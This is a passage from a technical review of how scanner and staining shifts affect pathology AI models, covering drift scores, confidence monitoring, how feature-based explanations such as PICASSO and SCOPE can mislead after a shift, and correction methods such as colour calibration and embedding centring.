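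All five tumour types in the CPTAC samples were also in the training data, but tissue processing, staining and scanners differed. Embeddings from the encoder H-optimus-v1 separated the two archives even within a single tumour type.

CPTAC samples also had fewer mutations than TCGA samples in all five tumour types, most markedly in two types of lung cancer. The model predicted fewer mutations in CPTAC too, but it exaggerated the gap, tending to predict too many in TCGA and too few in CPTAC. Technical differences could have caused this, as could differences in patients, tumours or the software that counted the mutations. Sartori and colleagues state that their analyses do not establish which factor was responsible.

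Comparing the same tumour types stratifies by diagnosis. This rules out a different mix of organs as an explanation, but not differences among tumours of the same type. Rescanning some CPTAC slides on a scanner used for TCGA would at least isolate the scanner's effect.

The signatures' relative proportions transferred better than their totals. Sartori and colleagues measured the agreement between predicted and actual proportions by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect. The median was above 0.8 for most tumour types in TCGA, and 0.65 to 0.78 in CPTAC. But a simple model that used only the tumour type did significantly better than these predictions in two of the five CPTAC types, and significantly worse in two others. The embeddings had clearly shifted, but predictions were still useful for some tumours, while totals were poor for others.

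### Does a larger distance mean lower accuracy?

Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*. They trained ten versions of an attention-based classifier on Camelyon slides to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They then applied the classifiers to 302 slides from a hospital in another country, and to four subsets of those slides selected by type of lymph node operation or type of breast cancer.

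To compute their drift score, the Fréchet Domain Distance, the researchers averaged the features of the 64 tiles with the most attention on each slide, then calculated the Fréchet distance between the two sets of slide averages. Changes in tissue that the model ignores therefore have little effect on the score. For each classifier, they correlated the score with the loss of performance, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for true and false positives and negatives.

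| Measure | What it compares | Mean correlation with performance loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Domain Distance | Features of the 64 tiles with most attention | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Representation shift | The same features, with another distance | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Deep ensemble | Uncertainty of several models together | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Difference of confidence | Average confidence of one model | −0.29 | 0.46 |

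The new score did best, but its correlation of 0.70 is weak evidence. Each correlation uses only five test sets, and these share slides. Even with five independent points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also chose the number of tiles by looking at the same correlations, which probably made the result look better. Sample size may have contributed too, because small samples inflate Fréchet distances and the smallest subset, with 68 slides of lobular cancer, had one of the largest losses. The study supports monitoring the tiles that the model attends to, but it doesn't show how to convert a distance into lost accuracy.

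The subsets also show why distance can fail to predict accuracy. At the new hospital, the average MCC was 0.72 for ductal cancer and 0.61 for lobular cancer, which is rarer and harder to recognise. The classifiers did better on the ductal slides than on the original Camelyon test set. Accuracy could therefore fall at a hospital that began to treat more lobular cancer, or rise at one that began to treat more ductal cancer, even if the stain and scanner stayed the same. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a shift that raises accuracy from one that lowers it.

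Guan and Zhou found an even sharper contrast. Their vision-language model, PathGen-CLIP, compares each tile with two phrases, one describing a tumour patch and one a normal patch, and chooses the closer. It had never trained on Camelyon. The table sets the drift scores of the two unfamiliar hospitals beside the model's performance there, relative to the three reference hospitals:

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
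|---|---|---|
| MMD, as a multiple of its baseline | About 25 | About 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of its baseline | About 130 | About 270 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The model did slightly better at the hospital with the larger shift, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. These distances have no sign, so they increase whether a scanner moves tumour and normal tiles closer together or further apart.

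The mammography researchers, Roschewitz and colleagues, had tested their correction on tiles from the same two hospitals, using a smaller network trained on the other three. The network's AUROC did not fall much at either hospital, so the images that badly hurt PathGen-CLIP's performance had little effect on how well another model separated tumour from normal tissue. No score calculated from the images alone could have predicted both results.

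But a stable AUROC doesn't rule out harm at a fixed threshold. Before the correction, the smaller network's balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted substantially at both hospitals. PathGen-CLIP may therefore need a new threshold at the Philips hospital too, even though Guan and Zhou found no loss of AUROC there.

### Watching the model's confidence

Guan and Zhou suggest monitoring the model's confidence alongside the images. Their simplest index is the average of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of tumour. A prediction of 0.80 contributes 0.60, and a prediction of 0.47 contributes 0.06. The index fell at the hospital where AUROC fell, and it rose at the other hospital.

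This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only two hospitals. Guan and Zhou drew each hospital's 20 batches from a single pool of tiles, so the batches are not 20 independent tests. Half the tiles in every batch were tumour, which also removed the effect of a changing case mix. In the lymph node study by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, the correlation for a similar comparison of confidence was −0.29, which was slightly in the wrong direction on average.

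An index like this can't detect confident mistakes. If a new scanner moved the predictions for benign tiles from 0.1 to 0.9, each tile would contribute 0.8 both before and after. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the term "silent failure" for a wrong prediction with high confidence. In *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022), a model trained to distinguish two types of lung cancer made such mistakes when it was given 4,015 tumours of neither type from other organs. It marked 78.5% as uncertain but confidently assigned the other 862 to one of its two types.

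A hospital can also try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. In the simplest version, a model whose confidence averages 95% should be right 95% of the time, but neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using older, labelled images, with a separate adjustment for each class because overconfidence is usually worst for common classes. In tests on everyday photographs and skin lesions, the average error of the estimated accuracy across four methods fell from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points, and the best method was off by 2.9. A hospital could use such an estimate to notice a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of two points.

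The adjustment also comes from the old images, so it may not fit the new ones. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift amplifies a model's own biases, which weakens any estimate based only on its outputs. It proposes combining those outputs with the predictions of a second, more general model.

### When accuracy figures miss the change

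In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied drift using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between 2016 and 2020, and a classifier for 14 findings. A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

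This doesn't prove that the classifier was safe to use during the pandemic. The AUROC measured how well it recognised the 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. An average over 14 findings can also hide a drop in the score for one. When the researchers simulated other shifts, the scores for single findings changed more than the averages did. Software had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have affected the labels too.

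Kore and colleagues also describe how a regular check against known diagnoses can go wrong. Suppose a hospital accepts at most 10% false alerts, and 90% of its patients are men. Each month it reviews alerts for 90 men and 10 women, and finds seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, or 9% in total. If the population changes to 90% women and the hospital keeps its old quotas, the review still gives 9%, although the true figure is now about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, apparently because it divides the false alerts by the correct ones instead of by all alerts.) With a drift monitor, the hospital could learn that it needs to draw a new sample.

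### Alarm or silence, harm or no harm

An alarm and a loss of accuracy can occur together or separately:

| Monitor | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Harm | Guan and Zhou's Hamamatsu hospital, where AUROC fell by about 0.25 |
| Alarm | No harm found | Their Philips hospital, where AUROC rose slightly |
| Silence | Harm | New grading rules, which change the correct answer for identical slides |
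| Silence | No harm | Two scanners of the same model, which gave nearly the same probabilities when Thiringer and colleagues scanned the same slides on both |

Harmful errors are most dangerous when they trigger no alarm. New grading rules can cause such errors, and so can a few unusual cases, which may be too rare to affect a drift score. If three of the 100 lung slides in a month contain a tumour from another organ, the monitor will probably not raise an alarm, even if the model confidently misclassifies all three.

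A monitor may also miss a change because it tests the wrong quantity. In their work on identifying shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of mammography scanners. With 250 examinations, a test of the model's outputs detected only 25% of these changes, while tests of image features detected at least 80%, except with an untrained encoder. Testing the outputs worked better for detecting changes in disease prevalence.

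Sensitivity also varies between groups of patients. In the X-ray experiments, the combined monitor reacted when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. With 500 images, it missed even a 50% enrichment with male patients. A hospital can only interpret the absence of an alarm if it has tested which changes its monitor would detect, for example by adding slides from another scanner to its baseline and checking when the alarm goes off.

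To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the hospital has to compare some of the model's answers with diagnoses. For models that detect or grade cancer, this is easier in pathology than in many other fields, because a pathologist's report usually follows within days. The pathologists should make these diagnoses without seeing the model's answers, which could influence them. If the model agreed with pathologists on 95% of slides at baseline and agrees on 180 of 200 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the new agreement rate runs from about 86% to 94%, so accuracy has probably fallen. For a model that predicts relapse within five years, the hospital has to wait years for the outcomes, and until then it can only investigate the cause of the alarm.

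## What does drift do to the explanation a pathologist sees?

Pathology software can show a pathologist both a model's answer and an explanation for it. After a distribution shift, the explanation can become wrong even if the answer stays right.

### What appears on the screen

Developers typically inspect attention-based models with a heatmap that colours each tile by its attention weight a_i. It shows which tiles count most, but not what the model found there, or whether it counts for or against the diagnosis. An attribution heatmap also shows the direction. If the classifier is linear, with weights w and offset b, its logit is a sum over the tiles,

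logit = a_1 (w · z_1) + a_2 (w · z_2) + … + a_n (w · z_n) + b,

and the heatmap colours each tile by its own term. Suppose a tile of scar tissue has an attention weight of 0.5 and a w · z of −1, while a tile of glands has 0.1 and 8. The attention heatmap highlights the scar, but the glands add 0.8 to the logit and the scar subtracts 0.5.

Both kinds of heatmap are less useful when the evidence is spread out. *SCALE* gives the example of a slide that a model classifies as negative for colon cancer, where the entire slide may support that result.

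A list of named features shows what the model responded to. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a preprint from June 2026, describe a system for producing such lists, called PICASSO. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Virchow2 embeddings of more than 120 million tiles, from over 11,000 TCGA slides and 32 types of cancer. Of its 40,960 features, about 10,000 are active on more than 0.1% of tiles. The autoencoder keeps only the 30 strongest features on each tile, and these explain over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. The missing part seems to matter little to the models that Kim and colleagues tested. When they replaced the embeddings with reconstructions, the predictions changed by less than 0.01 on average in Kullback–Leibler divergence. (A change from 50% to 57% is a divergence of about 0.01.)

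Integrated gradients ranks the features behind a prediction by their contributions to it. The method raises all activations together from zero to their actual values and measures how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. A feature's contribution is the output's average response to it, multiplied by its activation. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with every feature at zero.

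Software can also show example tiles where a feature is especially strong, or counterfactual images showing how the tissue would have to look for the model to change its answer. PICASSO and *SCALE* both make counterfactual images with a diffusion model, an image generator that here turns altered embeddings back into pictures of tissue.

Explanations can also be text. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a system that describes what distinguishes one class of slides from another. It has a fixed vocabulary of 989 terms, such as "signet ring cell", taken from the captions of teaching videos. A model trained on images and text gives each term a direction in the same space as the slide embeddings. SCOPE expresses each slide as a combination of about 25 terms, calculates how much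 each term contributes to the classifier's logit, and averages these contributions over the slides. A language model then turns the result into one to three sentences.

A shift can spoil any of these explanations in four ways:

| What goes wrong | What the pathologist sees | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on something other than its name says | "Cribriform glands" on benign tissue | Experts review active tiles from each site |
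| The feature is silent although the structure is present | No mention of the cribriform glands | Compare the feature with outlines drawn at the new site |
| The display scale no longer fits | A heatmap that is too red or too pale | Compare the heatmaps of paired rescans |
| The prediction now depends on other features | The same explanation as before | Remove the feature at each site and see whether the answer changes |

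### The name no longer fits

Two pathologists named each PICASSO feature by looking at the TCGA tiles where it was strongest. For subtler features, they also looked at generated images in which the feature gradually increased. Kim and colleagues had kept the TCGA tiles used for naming out of training, but they split TCGA by slide rather than by hospital, so the same hospital could supply both training and test tiles. They don't report checking the names at individual hospitals, inside or outside TCGA. Since TCGA slides have strong site signatures, a feature's name could describe how tissue looks when prepared at only some of the contributing hospitals.

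Kim and colleagues checked two features that matter to a model for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes. They compared the features with gene activity measured at thousands of spots in four lymph node samples from another source. The feature for tumour cells correlated at 0.49 with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial cells. The feature for tumour cells mixed with lymphocytes correlated at 0.37 with C2orf72, a candidate marker of metastatic breast cancer. These correlations give some outside support for the features' names. Gene activity is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the scanner, but four samples can't show whether the names stay accurate across hospitals.

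Studies of expert agreement have generally not compared sites:

| Study | What pathologists judged | Was agreement compared between sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (PICASSO) | Two named features on TCGA tiles | No comparison reported |
| *Histoscope* | Two, without knowing the software's labels, judged features on one colorectal dataset | No comparison reported |
| Lazard and colleagues (SCOPE) | One graded 11 of SCOPE's explanations, all for TCGA tasks | No; only a language model graded the explanations for a second archive |

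*Histoscope* also shows that software can be wrong about whether a feature has one meaning. The pathologists agreed with all 50 of the software's single-concept labels, but they found a single concept in 32 of the 38 features it had labelled as mixed. The labels differed mostly because the same tissue structure occurs in several diagnostic classes. A monitor that treated a weaker association with one diagnosis as a loss of meaning would therefore raise false alarms.

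A hospital can test whether a feature's name still fits by asking pathologists to describe its active tiles from the old and new sites, without telling them the name or the site. Using only the strongest tiles can hide a change. If tumour tiles still have activations of 3 to 5, and a new scanner has raised many benign tiles to just above the threshold, the top 20 tiles will show tumour at both sites. A random sample of all active tiles avoids this problem. In the earlier cribriform example, a new scanner reduced the share of active tiles that were tumour from 62.5% to about 40%. With 50 active tiles from each site, all from different patients, reviewers would find about 31 tumour tiles from the old site and 20 from the new one, a difference with a z-score of 2.2.

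Generated images are a poor substitute for real tiles in this test. If the lymphocyte feature starts to respond to specks of dye at a new hospital, PICASSO's image generator may draw lymphocytes where the slide has specks, because it learned from TCGA what tissue goes with each embedding. *SCALE* also found that changing a single feature often altered other parts of the image or left visible artefacts. Moving all the features towards those of example tiles gave more coherent images.

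The way SCOPE centres embeddings could also produce wrong names. Before choosing terms, SCOPE subtracts the average embedding of about 200,000 TCGA tiles. If a new scanner adds the same vector δ to every embedding, δ remains after the subtraction. SCOPE then either expresses δ in its 989 terms or leaves it unexplained, so a colour change could appear in the explanation as a kind of tissue. This is a prediction from the equations, and Lazard and colleagues did not test it with rescans.

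Some errors of this kind occur without a shift. The most common error a pathologist found in SCOPE's explanations was a structure unexpected in that organ. A hospital therefore needs to know the baseline site's error rate before it can attribute such errors to a new scanner.

### The feature is silent

Reviewing active tiles can't reveal that a feature responds less often than it used to. In the cribriform example, the feature is active on 30% of tumour tiles and 2% of benign tiles. If both rates fall by half, the share of active tiles that are tumour stays the same, and reviewers will find nothing wrong. But the feature now misses 85% of tumour tiles, up from 70%.

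To detect this failure, a pathologist at the new site has to outline the structure, and the hospital then counts how many outlined tiles activate the feature at its usual threshold. The pathologist should search the slides without the model's heatmap, because it would lead them to the glands the feature still detects. AUROC can stay the same while many tiles drop below the threshold, so the good AUROC of the cribriform map that Zafeiriou and colleagues tested at another hospital doesn't rule out this failure.

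In a top-k autoencoder such as PICASSO's, a feature can also go silent because others, such as those for blur, have become stronger.

Lazard and colleagues come closest to testing for missing structures in another archive. They applied classifiers trained on TCGA to CPTAC and compared SCOPE's explanations with pathologist-approved descriptions of each cancer. A language model counted the matches. Recall is the share of the reference description's features that appear in the explanation. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the explanation's claims that are correct.

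| Class | CPTAC slides | F1, random terms | F1, TCGA | F1, CPTAC | Recall, TCGA | Recall, CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, average of two types | 1,343 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Basal-like breast cancer | 261 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Colon cancer with microsatellite instability | 73 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The lung explanations transferred well. In breast cancer, the explanation for CPTAC included only about a quarter of the expected features, and its F1 score was not far above that of randomly chosen terms. The drop for colon cancer is less certain because the scores varied a lot between training runs.

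These results don't prove that the terms stopped responding. Lazard and colleagues point out that a small cohort may not contain everything in the reference description, and an explanation can't include what isn't on the slides. Outlining the expected structures on the CPTAC slides would settle the question. The scoring is also noisy. When the researchers repeated only the writing and grading for the same results, the F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.09. The language model's grades agreed well with a pathologist's (a correlation of 0.87 over 47 explanations), but nobody checked this on CPTAC.

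### The colours no longer fit

Suppose a heatmap colours a tile red if a feature's activation is above 2.5, and four tiles have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A new scanner adds 1 to each, so two tiles are now red instead of one. The tiles' ranking by activation is unchanged, but a pathologist would think the structure covers twice the area. Filiot and colleagues found that scanners shift embeddings by roughly the same amount on all the tiles they plotted, so errors like this are plausible.

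Software could instead rescale each heatmap so that the highest value on the slide is always red. That would hide the added 1, but it would also put a red spot on a benign slide whose highest activation is only 0.2.

To test the display, a laboratory can compare heatmaps from paired rescans using both correlation and mean absolute difference. If rescanning shifts every activation by the same amount, 1, the mean absolute difference is 1, but the correlation is also 1 because it ignores a constant difference. A high correlation with a large difference therefore suggests that the scale needs adjusting, while a low correlation means that the pattern itself has changed. Repeat scans on one machine provide the baseline for both measures.

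Few studies seem to have directly measured how heatmaps change between scanners. *UWarp* (2025) comes close. It describes software that aligns scans precisely enough to compare small regions, and applies it to a model that predicts how well a breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. For each pair of five scanners, it compares the model's scores for 5,000 tiles and 50 slides. Tile scores consistently correlated less well between scanners than whole-slide scores did, and differed more.

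The model's slide score is the median of its tile scores, which helps explain this. If five tiles score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on one scanner, and 0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on another, the slide score is 0.5 both times, but a heatmap would highlight opposite ends of the tissue. A stable slide score is therefore weak evidence of a stable heatmap. *UWarp* measures tile predictions, though, and attention weights or learned features could be more or less stable.

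Witte and colleagues compared heatmaps of their learned features from two scanners by eye only and didn't calculate agreement. They also chose the images with the highest activations on each scanner, which leaves out tissue where a feature activated strongly on one scanner but not on the other.

The images for a better test already exist. Ryu and colleagues aligned 480 regions across five scanners, and Filiot and colleagues aligned 16,278 tile positions across PLISM's stains and scanners. A test of stain changes could also use the simulations by Schoenpflug and colleagues, which alter the stain on a single image and so keep the tissue perfectly aligned. They used these simulations to compare predictions and found that more accurate models are not necessarily more stable. They caution that blood, necrosis and heavily pigmented tissue would need more sophisticated simulation, so heatmaps of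 those areas would remain largely untested.

Average agreement over all tiles can also be high when the heatmaps disagree on the tiles that most affect the prediction. When *SCALE* edited about 1% of the tissue tiles on prostate slides from Gleason pattern 4 towards pattern 5, the model's probability of pattern 5 rose above 0.9. On a slide with 1,000 tiles, the heatmaps could agree on 990 and differ on the ten that determine the grade. A laboratory should therefore also report agreement on the tiles that contribute most to the prediction.

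### The prediction depends on something else

A feature can keep its meaning, frequency and strength while the model stops needing it. The model's weights don't have to change for this to happen. Suppose a model calls a tile tumour if this logit is above zero:

logit = 2 × cribriform + 1 × unnamed feature − 3.

| | Cribriform | Unnamed feature | Logit | Logit without the cribriform feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
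| Old scanner | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| New scanner | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The cribriform feature contributes 4 to the logit on both scanners, and a list of named features would look the same. But on the new scanner, the model would classify the tile as tumour even without cribriform glands. If the unnamed feature responds to dark staining, the model could also classify darkly stained benign tissue as tumour.

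Feature removal can detect this if the hospital repeats it at each site with the same features. In their audit of the lymph node model, Kim and colleagues removed features in order of importance from 1,000 images that the model had classified as tumour. Removing the top five changed the answer to normal in over 80% of the images. The model's training data, CAMELYON16, came from two Dutch hospitals, but Kim and colleagues don't report results for each hospital separately. If removing the same five features changed 80% of answers at one hospital and 40% at the other, the explanation would be much less complete at the second. The removal results of Zafeiriou and colleagues come from only one hospital.

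SCOPE also calculates the part of the logit that its terms don't explain, and Lazard and colleagues tested the classifier without this remainder. For lung cancer, the AUROC barely changed in either archive. It fell by 0.06 on TCGA and 0.09 on CPTAC for breast cancer, and by 0.03 and 0.12 for colon cancer. More of the useful information therefore seems to lie outside the named terms in the colon slides from CPTAC than in those from TCGA, although 73 CPTAC slides are too few to be confident. A hospital could track this drop from site to site, but it would need diagnoses to calculate the AUROC.

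### Can named features make a shift visible?

Named features can also help a pathologist notice a shift that doesn't show in the model's probability. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of cancer both before and after a scanner change, but the features listed beside it change from "cribriform glands, fused glands" to "cribriform glands, blur". The pathologist can then have the slide rescanned. In the three-scanner test by Zafeiriou and colleagues, the named features' share of activation fell on Hamamatsu scans, and this drop was visible without any diagnosis.

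PICASSO's experiment with tissue folds supports this argument. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on tiles where folds occurred mostly with normal tissue, then tested it on tiles where folds occurred with tumour. Its sensitivity, the share of tumour tiles it recognised, dropped from 0.990 to 0.612. Five PICASSO features respond to folds, so an explanation that included these features could have shown what the missed tumours had in common. Setting the five features to zero raised the sensitivity to 0.950 without retraining.

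The experiment was easier than a real case because the researchers had created the problem themselves and used 2,000 labelled tiles to find the fold features. They report only sensitivity, so it isn't clear whether the correction caused more false alarms on normal tissue.

The argument holds only for shifts that change the features shown to the pathologist. If the cribriform feature stops activating on a slide that has cribriform glands, the list looks the same as it would for a slide without them. If the model starts to rely on an unnamed feature, the list may not change. A familiar feature name could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Pathologists judged the features or the explanations in the PICASSO and SCOPE studies, but neither study tested whether seeing them helps pathologists catch the model's mistakes on shifted slides.

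Software could make a misleading feature name easier to spot by showing the tile that activated the feature next to several tiles that activated it at the baseline site. If the new tile shows benign glands and the baseline tiles show cribriform ones, a pathologist can see that the label is wrong without a drift score.

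## Can the shift be removed from the features?

A laboratory can correct for a technical shift by adjusting the scanner's images, the embeddings or the encoder. Any of these corrections can improve a model's predictions while making its features harder to monitor and explain.

### Correcting the scanner's colours

A laboratory can calibrate a scanner by scanning a slide with patches of known colour. Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*, tested a commercial slide with patches of stained biopolymer. A spectrophotometer measures the true colour of each patch, and comparing these values with the scan gives a colour profile for that scanner. If the scanner records a red value of 210 where the true value is 200, software can use the profile to convert 210 back to 200. (Real profiles convert red, green and blue together.)

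The researchers trained two grading systems on 3,651 prostate biopsies scanned on a Leica Aperio AT2. One used networks trained specifically for the task, and the other used embeddings from UNI. They trained each system once on original images and once on calibrated ones, then tested each version on images of the same kind from three other hospitals, each with a different Hamamatsu scanner. The table shows agreement with pathologists' grades, measured by a weighted kappa in which an error of two grades counts twice as much as an error of one.

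| Hospital | Biopsies | Task-specific networks, original | Task-specific networks, calibrated | UNI, original | UNI, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
| Aarhus | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.424 | 0.459 |
| Stavanger | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.547 | 0.670 |

Agreement rose in every comparison, but UNI's improvement was significant only at Stavanger. Calibration seems to have worked mainly by moving predictions relative to the decision threshold. At Stavanger, it raised the task-specific system's sensitivity for detecting cancer from 52% to 90%, while AUROC fell slightly from 0.982 to 0.976. This fits the rescans by Thiringer and colleagues, in which the scanner changed the predicted probabilities more than how the slides ranked.

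The same kind of movement can also reduce sensitivity. With UNI at Stavanger, calibration raised specificity from 67% to 85% but lowered sensitivity from 97% to 91%. On these 860 biopsies, that is about 108 fewer false alarms and 14 more missed cancers.

Two software methods that adjust colours without a calibration slide were less consistent. The Macenko method, which estimates the dye colours on each slide and matches them to a reference, lowered the task-specific system's kappa at Stavanger from 0.439 to 0.281. A generative network trained on each hospital's slides reached 0.623 at Stavanger but only 0.368 at Aarhus, where 30 slides were available for training. Such networks can also alter the tissue structures in the image.

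Physical calibration doesn't correct differences in staining or tissue preparation. It may do little when a laboratory replaces a Leica AT2 with a GT450, because Ryu and colleagues found that this switch changed the learned features but barely changed the colour statistics. For two of the four collections, Ji and colleagues scanned the calibration slide more than a year before or after the biopsies, so a profile made closer in time might have worked better. One of the researchers, Richard Salmon, founded and runs the company that makes the slide, so an independent test would be useful.

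### Subtracting a hospital's average

Mean-centring subtracts a hospital's average embedding from each of its tiles. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. At hospital A, benign tiles are at (2, 1) and tumour tiles at (4, 1), in equal numbers. Hospital B has the same mix, but its scanner adds (1, 3), which puts benign tiles at (3, 4) and tumour tiles at (5, 4). Subtracting the averages, (3, 1) for A and (4, 4) for B, puts benign tiles at (−1, 0) and tumour tiles at (1, 0) for both hospitals.

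Centring requires no diagnoses, only a record of which hospital each slide came from. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested it on 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals. They trained cancer classifiers on slides from four hospitals and tested them on slides from the fifth, using each hospital as the test site once.

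The site signature was measured by predicting each slide's hospital from its 15 nearest neighbours. Centring lowered the accuracy from 0.910 to 0.709. Always guessing the hospital with the most slides would score 0.52, so centring removed about half of the accuracy above that baseline.

The neighbour test shows that a substantial site signature remains after centring, although Vanchhay and colleagues describe centring as removing most of the hospital signal. They also report that the maximum mean discrepancy between hospitals fell from 35.96 to 0.54. This is weaker evidence than the neighbour test because they used the linear form of the measure, which compares only the averages, and centring makes the averages nearly equal by design.

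They also tried methods that correct the spread of the embeddings. Whitening transforms each hospital's embeddings so that all entries have the same variance and are uncorrelated. CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the covariance of one set of embeddings to that of another. The table gives results for the researchers' own classifier.

| Correction | Accuracy at recognising the hospital | AUROC for cancer |
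|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.820 |
| Subtract each hospital's average | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| CORAL or whitening | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.814 (CORAL), 0.825 (whitening) |
| Subtract each slide's average | Not given | 0.817 |

Whitening and CORAL removed more of the site signature than centring but did not improve classification further. Vanchhay and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences in covariance identify the hospital but are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Another possible explanation is that whitening amplifies directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise.

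Centring each slide separately lowered the AUROC by 0.003 compared with no correction. Repeated runs of one configuration differed by about 0.007, so none of these small differences is reliable. If the drop is real, a likely reason is that a slide's average contains evidence about the diagnosis. If one slide is nearly all tumour and another is entirely benign, subtracting each slide's average moves both sets of tiles to around zero.

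AUROC within one hospital is also a poor test of centring, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the order of the slides. Accuracy at a fixed threshold could reveal a benefit that AUROC misses, but for ACMIL, another classifier, it fell from 76.0% to 73.4% after centring. The clearest improvement was for a simple classifier that takes each embedding entry's maximum over the slide, whose average AUROC across hospitals rose from 0.843 to 0.851. When the researchers pooled the slides from all five hospitals, no classifier improved significantly.

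Using more than ten unlabelled slides to estimate a new hospital's average changed the mean AUROC by less than 0.001. Using the average of the four training hospitals instead, with no slides from the new one, lowered the AUROC by only 0.002, so it hardly depended on how accurately the researchers had estimated the average. A feature's prevalence, meaning how often it exceeds a threshold, is more sensitive to errors in the average. With ten slides, the standard error of the average is about a third of the standard deviation between slides, which could noticeably change the prevalence.

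### Learning a correction from paired rescans

Paired rescans can provide a more targeted correction because they show how each scanner changes the same tissue. Carloni and colleagues use them to train a small network that converts frozen embeddings into new ones before the classifier reads them. Their training objective, ScanGen, is

loss = (1 − α) d_same² + α max(0, r − d_diff)²,

where d_same is the cosine distance between new embeddings of one specimen on two scanners, and d_diff is the distance between two specimens on one scanner. The first term pulls rescans together. The second pushes different specimens apart until their distance reaches r. Without it, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same embedding.

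With α = 0.2 and r = 1, distances of 0.3 between rescans and 0.4 between specimens give a loss of 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.144. If training changes these distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.016. The researchers add this loss to the usual one for predicting EGFR mutations, so the network must also preserve information useful for that task. They used 54 specimens scanned on several machines for the ScanGen loss and 1,144 public slides for mutation prediction. The test specimens were scanned on the same six scanners.

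| Encoder | CoV across scanners, before → after | AUROC for EGFR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |
| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |

The coefficient of variation (CoV) fell for every encoder, by 8% to 69%, and AUROC rose slightly. But the variation between magnifications grew by 11% for Prov-GigaPath. AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.828 with one of the three other aggregators tested on H-Optimus-0 embeddings.

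The CoV can also fall without closer agreement, because it divides the spread of the logits by their mean. Adding 2 to logits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 lowers the ratio from 0.54 to 0.07 without bringing them closer together. The rise in AUROC doesn't rule this out. A count of the patients whose class changed between scanners would be easier to interpret.

Training on only three scanner types still improved the CoV across all six test scanners by 27%, and the gains levelled off at five types. The weakest combinations most often included both Leica models, so a laboratory with a limited budget should probably choose dissimilar scanners.

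In the October preprint *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) try to avoid the need for paired scans at a new hospital. Their method learns from paired rescans, then estimates the correction for each region from other regions of the same slide. This reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue on different scanners by 16% to 39%. Only 6% to 9% of that reduction came from using the same slide, and regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner gave the rest. The test used 48 SCORPION slides and did not measure diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether predictions or explanations improve.

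Witte and colleagues set scanner-linked features to zero, and Kim and colleagues did the same to fold features. Both methods also correct the embedding without changing the encoder.

### Retraining the encoder

In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported fine-tuning ten pathology foundation models to make them less sensitive to scanners and staining. The average PathoROB robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81 and UNI2-h from 0.76 to 0.91, but the original Phikon reached only 0.63.

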